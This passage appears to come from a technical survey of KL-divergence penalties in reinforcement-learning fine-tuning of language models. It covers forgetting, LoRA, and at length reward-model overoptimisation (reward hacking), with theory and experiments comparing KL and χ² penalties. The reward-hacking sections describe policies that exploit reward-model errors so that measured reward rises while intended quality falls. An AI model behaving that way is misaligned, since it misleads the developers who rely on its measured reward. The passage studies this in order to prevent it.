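Developers have changed or removed the penalty for different reasons. ProRL's developers found that a penalty toward a fixed reference could dominate the loss and slow learning. GLM-5's developers removed it to speed up improvement. In TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the developers set β to zero. They saw instabilities in runs of more than ten turns but none below five. Lambert concludes that the main danger in such long tasks is drift from the policy that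 generated the samples, and that masks like DPPO's now do the most to limit it.

Other methods apply the penalty only at certain stages of training or to certain tokens. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) trains a model to reason in a new language. It resets the reference model and adds a KL penalty only late in training, when the policy is most likely to drift. Removing both the reset and the penalty lowered performance substantially, but the comparison doesn't separate their effects. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) keeps the original model as the reference and applies the d²/2 penalty only to tokens with an advantage of exactly zero, where the reward provides no signal.

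Dropping the KL penalty toward the reference model removes the guarantee relative to the starting model, but it doesn't weaken any guarantee of improvement over the previous policy, because the penalty never provided one.

### Forgetting

Another reason to keep a reference model is to preserve abilities that the reward doesn't measure. Shenfeld and colleagues, cited by Lambert, found that forgetting of earlier tasks closely tracked KL(π_ref‖π), measured on the new task's data (R² = 0.96). Reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning for the same performance on the new task, because it trains on the model's own samples and so tends to find solutions close to the starting model. In a navigation study by Chu and colleagues, accuracy under changed rules rose from 80.8% to 91.8% after reinforcement learning but fell to 1.3% after supervised fine-tuning.

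Some protection therefore comes without a penalty, but it may not last. *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?* (2026) trained models in artificial worlds small enough for exact calculation. Its measure of retention held at 0.95 over 50,000 steps with a penalty coefficient of β = 0.04, but without a penalty it fell from 0.77 to 0.63 and was still falling.

If a policy completely stops producing an occasional behaviour of the reference model, KL(π‖π_ref) can stay small while KL(π_ref‖π) becomes infinite. The usual objective penalizes KL(π‖π_ref), so it does little to discourage losing an ability, even though KL(π_ref‖π) is the one that predicted forgetting. The multi-agent recipe also limits KL(π_ref‖π) by training the model to imitate the original model's answers to general prompts. In either order, a penalty computed only on the training prompts does not directly limit changes on other prompts.

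### Low-rank fine-tuning without a penalty

Restricting which weights can change may also hold a policy near its starting point. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weight matrices and adds to each one a trainable matrix of small rank r. Rottman and colleagues trained models with 1 to 3 billion parameters from three families on school maths problems using GRPO, with and without a KL penalty of β = 0.05. Across ranks from 4 to 128, removing the penalty changed average accuracy by between −0.7 and +2.2 percentage points on three tests, with no consistent direction. By the reported run times, it saved 5 to 11% of training time. (The paper's text gives 7 to 20%, which matches the savings in minutes.)

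The KL from the starting model grew with the rank, increasing about tenfold from low to high ranks. For a single-layer network, Rottman and colleagues derive an upper bound on the KL that also grows with the rank. But for a layer 2,048 units wide, the part of the bound that contains the rank rises by only 43% between ranks 4 and 128, so it doesn't by itself explain the size of the increase.

In one of their comparisons, they trained a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model. With full fine-tuning, the reward collapsed to zero without the penalty and ended at 3.0 with it. With LoRA at rank 16, it ended just below 4.0 either way. LoRA also reduced the KL far more than the penalty did. These are single runs of 300 steps with the same learning rate throughout, and a lower rate might have prevented the collapse in full fine-tuning. Low rank restricts the directions in which the weights can move, but a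 policy can still lose reward in those directions, so low rank doesn't supply the guarantee that comes with F either.

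## When the measured reward is not the intended value

Every guarantee so far concerns the reward that training optimises, which is often a proxy for something harder to measure. Developers train many language models against a reward model, a network trained on people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answer they would prefer. The network makes mistakes, and a policy that exploits them can increase the measured reward while its answers get worse, which is called reward hacking or overoptimisation. Developers penalise the policy's distance from the reference model partly to prevent this, so this section considers what staying close to that model implies for the intended reward.

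J(π) is still the expected measured reward. U(π) is the expected intended reward, where u(x, y) is the intended reward for answer y to prompt x.

### What closeness guarantees by itself

Suppose the intended reward lies between 0 and 1. For a single prompt, the fall is

U(π_ref) − U(π) = Σ_y [π_ref(y|x) − π(y|x)] u(x, y).

In the worst case, every answer that lost probability has an intended reward of 1 and every answer that gained has 0. The sum is then all the probability that moved, which is the TV. Averaging over prompts and applying Pinsker's inequality gives

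U(π_ref) − U(π) ≤ TV(π, π_ref) ≤ √(KL/2),

where the distributions are over whole answers and the KL can take either order.

| KL | Largest possible fall in intended reward |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 2.24, which is no limit at all |

The bound stops being informative at a KL of 2. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality never becomes completely uninformative, but at a KL of 10 it allows a fall of 0.99998.

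We can also write the limit in terms of the penalty coefficient β. If the policy scores no worse than the reference on the penalised objective, β KL(π‖π_ref) is at most the gain in measured reward, as shown in the previous section. If the measured reward also lies between 0 and 1, that gain is at most √(KL/2). Then KL ≤ 1/(2β²), so the intended reward falls by at most 1/(2β). At the common setting β = 0.05, this bound is 10. Lowering it to 0.1 requires β = 5, which also limits the gain in measured reward to 0.1.

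The argument requires no assumption about how the two rewards are related, so it holds even if training optimises the opposite of what the developers want. Guaranteeing that the intended reward *rises* does require an assumption about the errors in the measured reward.

### Experiments with a stand-in for people

Human judgements are too expensive to collect at every stage of such an experiment. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels. They then optimised policies against the smaller models, using PPO or best-of-n sampling, and tracked the gold score. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers and keeps the one with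 the highest measured reward.

The gold score first rose and then fell. With d = √KL(π‖π_ref), these curves fitted it:

- best-of-n: d(a − b d)
- reinforcement learning: d(a − b ln d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model, and larger reward models had a smaller b for reinforcement learning. By these formulas, the gold score returns to its starting level at 4 times the KL of the peak for best-of-n, and at 7.4 times for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and its predictions held up to 60,000.

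*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) found that the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, whatever the coefficient on the KL penalty, so the penalty worked like stopping early. At a given KL, the penalty raised the measured reward without a detectable gain in the gold score, though this result could be sensitive to the training settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train the policy on preference pairs with no separate reward model.

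Gao and colleagues had no simple rule for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026). They assume that intended rewards are independent normal draws with standard deviation σ, and prove two upper bounds on the gain.

The first upper bound on the gain depends on the divergence K = KL(π‖π_ref). For any function f, the average of f under π is at most K plus the logarithm of the average of exp(f) under π_ref. Setting f = t(u − U(π_ref)) shows that the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2. Choosing t to minimize this expression gives a bound of σ√(2K), which holds however good the reward model is.

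The second ceiling on the gain depends on the amount of comparison data. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, so the gain from them cannot exceed the gain from picking the best of those answers. This limits it to about σ√(2 ln(2M)), or less if only some of the answers are relevant to a given prompt. Doubling this ceiling requires raising M to roughly the fourth power.

In the experiments, a 70-billion-parameter gold model labelled between 600 and 300,000 pairs. The square root of ln M fitted the peak gold scores with an R² of 0.95 to 0.99, far better than M or √M, but ln M fitted nearly as well, and slightly better for the smallest reward model with noisy labels. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted up to 8,192 sampled answers per prompt and did not train a policy. Their theory explains why the gold score stops rising, but not why it falls. The reward model in their proof gives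 each answer its average intended reward given the data, and optimising that score harder does not lower the intended reward on average.

### Heavy-tailed errors

The proof of the first ceiling requires the average of exp(tu) to be finite. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) considers measured rewards whose errors violate this condition. A random variable X is heavy-tailed if e^(tx) × Pr(X > x) grows without limit for every t > 0, which means that large values are more common than under any exponential distribution. The paper proves that if the measured reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, then for any target reward and any positive limit on KL(π‖π_ref), some policy has an expected measured reward above the target and a KL below the limit.

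1. Choose a threshold t and raise the total probability of answers with a reward above t to c/t. This adds about c or more to the expected reward.
2. The KL is at most about (c/t) × ln(1/Pr(reward > t)).
3. With a heavy tail, that logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the KL goes to zero as t grows, for any c.

If the intended reward lies between 0 and 1, the TV bound shows that it hardly changes at such a small KL.

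Suppose the measured reward is the intended reward plus an independent error that exceeds x with probability 1/x³ for x ≥ 1. The error averages 1.5 under the reference policy. The new policy raises the probability of errors above t to t^(−0.8), but keeps relative probabilities the same among answers with errors above t and among the rest. Since it selects answers only by their error, the average intended reward doesn't change. The last column gives χ²(π‖π_ref), the χ² divergence from the previous section.

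| Threshold t | Probability of a larger error, reference | Probability, new policy | Average error | KL(π‖π_ref) | χ²(π‖π_ref) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.025 | 5.2 | 0.23 | 631 |
| 10⁴ | 10⁻¹² | 0.00063 | 11.0 | 0.012 | 400,000 |
| 10⁶ | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.000016 | 25.3 | 0.00047 | 250 million |
| 10¹⁰ | 10⁻³⁰ | 10⁻⁸ | 151.5 | 0.0000005 | 10¹⁴ |

The measured reward grows as the KL shrinks, so the penalised objective has no maximum for any β. Here a KL of 0.012 raises the average error by 9.5, but it could raise it by at most 0.16 if the error were normal with standard deviation 1.

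The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues also prove a positive result for light tails. Suppose the measured reward r is u + X, where u is the intended reward and X is an error independent of u. The factor exp(r/β) in the KL-penalised optimum then splits into exp(u/β) × exp(X/β). If both factors have finite averages, u has the same distribution under the optimum as it would without the error.

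Independence is a lot to ask, though. In one of their examples, the intended reward is standard normal, and the error is normal with variance 4 when the intended reward is between −1 and 1 and zero otherwise. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of intended reward. Yet selecting for ever higher measured reward sends the intended reward to 1, not to infinity. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but within that range selection favours the top end.)

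The scores of open reward models appear light-tailed so far. Kwa and colleagues examined the scores of 30,000 random token sequences and 16,000 model-written ones, and searched for sequences with extreme scores. The best sequence they found was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35, and doing so would raise the average reward by only about 0.026. They therefore suspect that the falling gold scores that Gao and colleagues reported came from errors that depend on the intended reward.

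### Why χ² succeeds where KL does not

Developers can check a reward model's accuracy on answers from the reference policy. What they need is a way to carry that accuracy over to the new policy. Let e = r − u be the error, s its standard deviation under the reference, and w = π/π_ref. The measured gain minus the intended gain is the average of (w − 1)(e − mean of e) under the reference, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality this is at most s√χ². Therefore

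U(π) − U(π_ref) ≥ J(π) − J(π_ref) − s√χ²(π‖π_ref).

*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) uses a similar lemma. The lemma requires only that the error have finite variance, as it does in the worked case. A comparable bound with KL needs a finite average of exp(te), which is why KL fails to detect the policies in the table, while χ² becomes very large for them. If the variance is infinite, the χ² bound fails too.

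Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, extend the idea to policies that act over many steps. They assume only that the measured and intended rewards have a correlation of ρ > 0 over the states and actions that a base policy visits. Elsewhere the two can differ by any amount, but the new policy must not go anywhere the base policy never goes. With returns rescaled by 1 − γ, and each gain divided by that reward's standard deviation under the base policy,

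intended gain ≥ (1/ρ) × [measured gain − √((1 − ρ²) χ²)],

where χ² compares the visitation distributions of state-action pairs. The proof is the one above, applied to the part of the measured reward that is uncorrelated with the intended one.

The base policy scores zero on the right-hand side, so maximising that side cannot lower the intended reward. The bound can also guarantee an improvement, because the measured gain can be as large as √χ² and the penalty is smaller than that for any ρ above zero. With ρ = 0.5, the guaranteed gain is at most 0.27√χ². Whether any policy can reach that maximum depends on the environment. In practice, nobody knows ρ, because calculating it requires the intended reward.

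The penalty has to cover the states a policy visits because small changes in action can add up. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, the measured reward includes the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step keeps its action probabilities close to the base policy's, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range.

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) adds a χ² penalty to the KL penalty when training on a fixed set of preference pairs. With rewards between 0 and 1, the optimal policy can then multiply an answer's probability by at most 1 + 1/β, compared with up to exp(1/β) under KL alone. At β = 0.05, these limits are 21 and 485 million.

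The learned policy provably falls short of any comparison policy by at most a constant times √(C/n), where C is 1 plus the comparison policy's χ² divergence from the reference. This holds if preferences follow a standard logistic model, the policy class contains the penalised optimum, and the rewards implied by the policies are bounded. The constant grows exponentially with the range of the rewards, and the best β depends on quantities that cannot be determined from the data.

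Their example has a safe answer with a reward of ½ and a reference probability of ½. Two rare answers have a reference probability of 1/(2n) each, one with a reward of 1 and the other with 0. The remaining answer is worthless. With a probability of about 13%, the data contain neither rare answer, and the reward model may then confuse the two. For n = 1,000, the optimum under the confused model is:

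| Penalty | Probability of safe answer | Probability of bad rare answer | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.50 | 0.0005 | 0.25 |
| KL, β = 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.02 |
| KL, β = 0.145 | 0.94 | 0.03 | 0.47 |
| χ² and KL, β = 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.005 | 0.50 |
| χ² and KL, β = 0.005 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.48 |

A KL penalty with a well-chosen β does nearly as well here, and Huang and colleagues need a more elaborate example to rule out every β. The χ² penalty is much less sensitive to the choice of β.

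Neither penalty corrects a measured reward that ranks outputs wrongly. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generation, points out that if two outputs are equally likely under the reference, the KL optimum gives higher probability to the one with the higher measured reward. Lowering β increases the ratio between the two probabilities.

### The case for KL, and direct comparisons

The TV bound understates how well KL(π‖π_ref) protects against disasters that the reference policy almost never produces. If an outcome has probability p under the reference and q under the new policy, the KL is at least q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)). For p = 10⁻¹², a KL of 0.1 limits q to 0.005, a KL of 1 to 0.04 and a KL of 10 to 0.39. A limit on TV would let q exceed p by the same amount however small p is. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues argue for KL over TV for this reason in *RL, but don't do anything I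 wouldn't do* (2024).

They also identify a weakness in that protection. The reference is usually a model that imitates people, and it may give some probability to actions those people would never take. A policy identical to the imitator would then have zero KL from it but infinite KL from the people. For an idealised Bayesian imitator, they prove that after an unprecedented event, a policy can get close to the maximum measured reward with only a modest KL from the imitator, however safely the people behaved.

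KL is also easier to use on long answers, because it adds up over tokens while χ² compounds. In the earlier importance-sampling example, where 1,000 choices shift from even odds to 0.55 and 0.45, the KL is 5 but χ² is about 21,000. Even with ρ = 0.9, the bound of Laidlaw and colleagues would require a measured gain of more than 63 standard deviations. The theory for KL is also more developed, because most earlier analyses assumed it. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) notes this and extends the theory to other divergences.

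Laidlaw and colleagues compared the penalties directly. These are median intended rewards over five runs, with the best coefficient for each penalty:

| Task | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | KL on visited state-action pairs | χ² on visited state-action pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.4 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.3 | −29.6 | −12.2 | −11.7 | −11.2 |
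| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Gridworld | 5.9 | 2.4 | 6.3 | 6.9 | 9.2 |
| Language model | 16.4 | 9.2 | 16.8 | Same as on actions | 16.9 |

Any of the penalties was far better than none. On glucose control, penalizing divergence in visits rather than actions mattered much more than using χ² rather than KL. The language model gives a single answer to each prompt, so penalties on actions and visits are the same, and the difference between KL and χ² is within the spread of the runs. Choosing the best coefficient required the intended reward, which a developer would not have.

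Huang and colleagues found a similar pattern on a summarisation task with a 1-billion-parameter model. At the usual setting, β = 0.05 and one pass over the data, their method won 56.5% of comparisons and the KL-based method won 55.8%. With β = 0.005 and four passes, their method won 51.6% and the KL-based method won 0.5%. Their method penalises divergence more at the same β, so these results are evidence that it tolerates a bad setting better, not that its best win rate is higher.

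Three papers from 2026 support the view that KL penalties help against reward hacking but may not be the best way to prevent it. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* associates smaller KL penalties with more reward hacking. In *iADD*, a KL penalty made image models more robust to hacking, but the paper's own method did better without one. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* optimises against the worst reward consistent with a given correlation, and reports better worst-case returns than the method of Laidlaw and colleagues.

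*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) steers training towards regions where the objective is flat, because reward models tend to be more accurate there. This method outperformed a KL penalty across several language-model tasks. The paper also found that resetting the reference model leads to flatter regions, which is a reason to reset it besides the faster progress described in the previous section.

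Lambert also says the penalty now plays a smaller part because rewards from automatic checks, such as whether a maths answer is correct, are much less prone to overoptimisation than reward models. These rewards can still be overoptimised, as in the maths training in the gradient-regularisation experiments, where the policy focused too much on the format that the checking rules rewarded.
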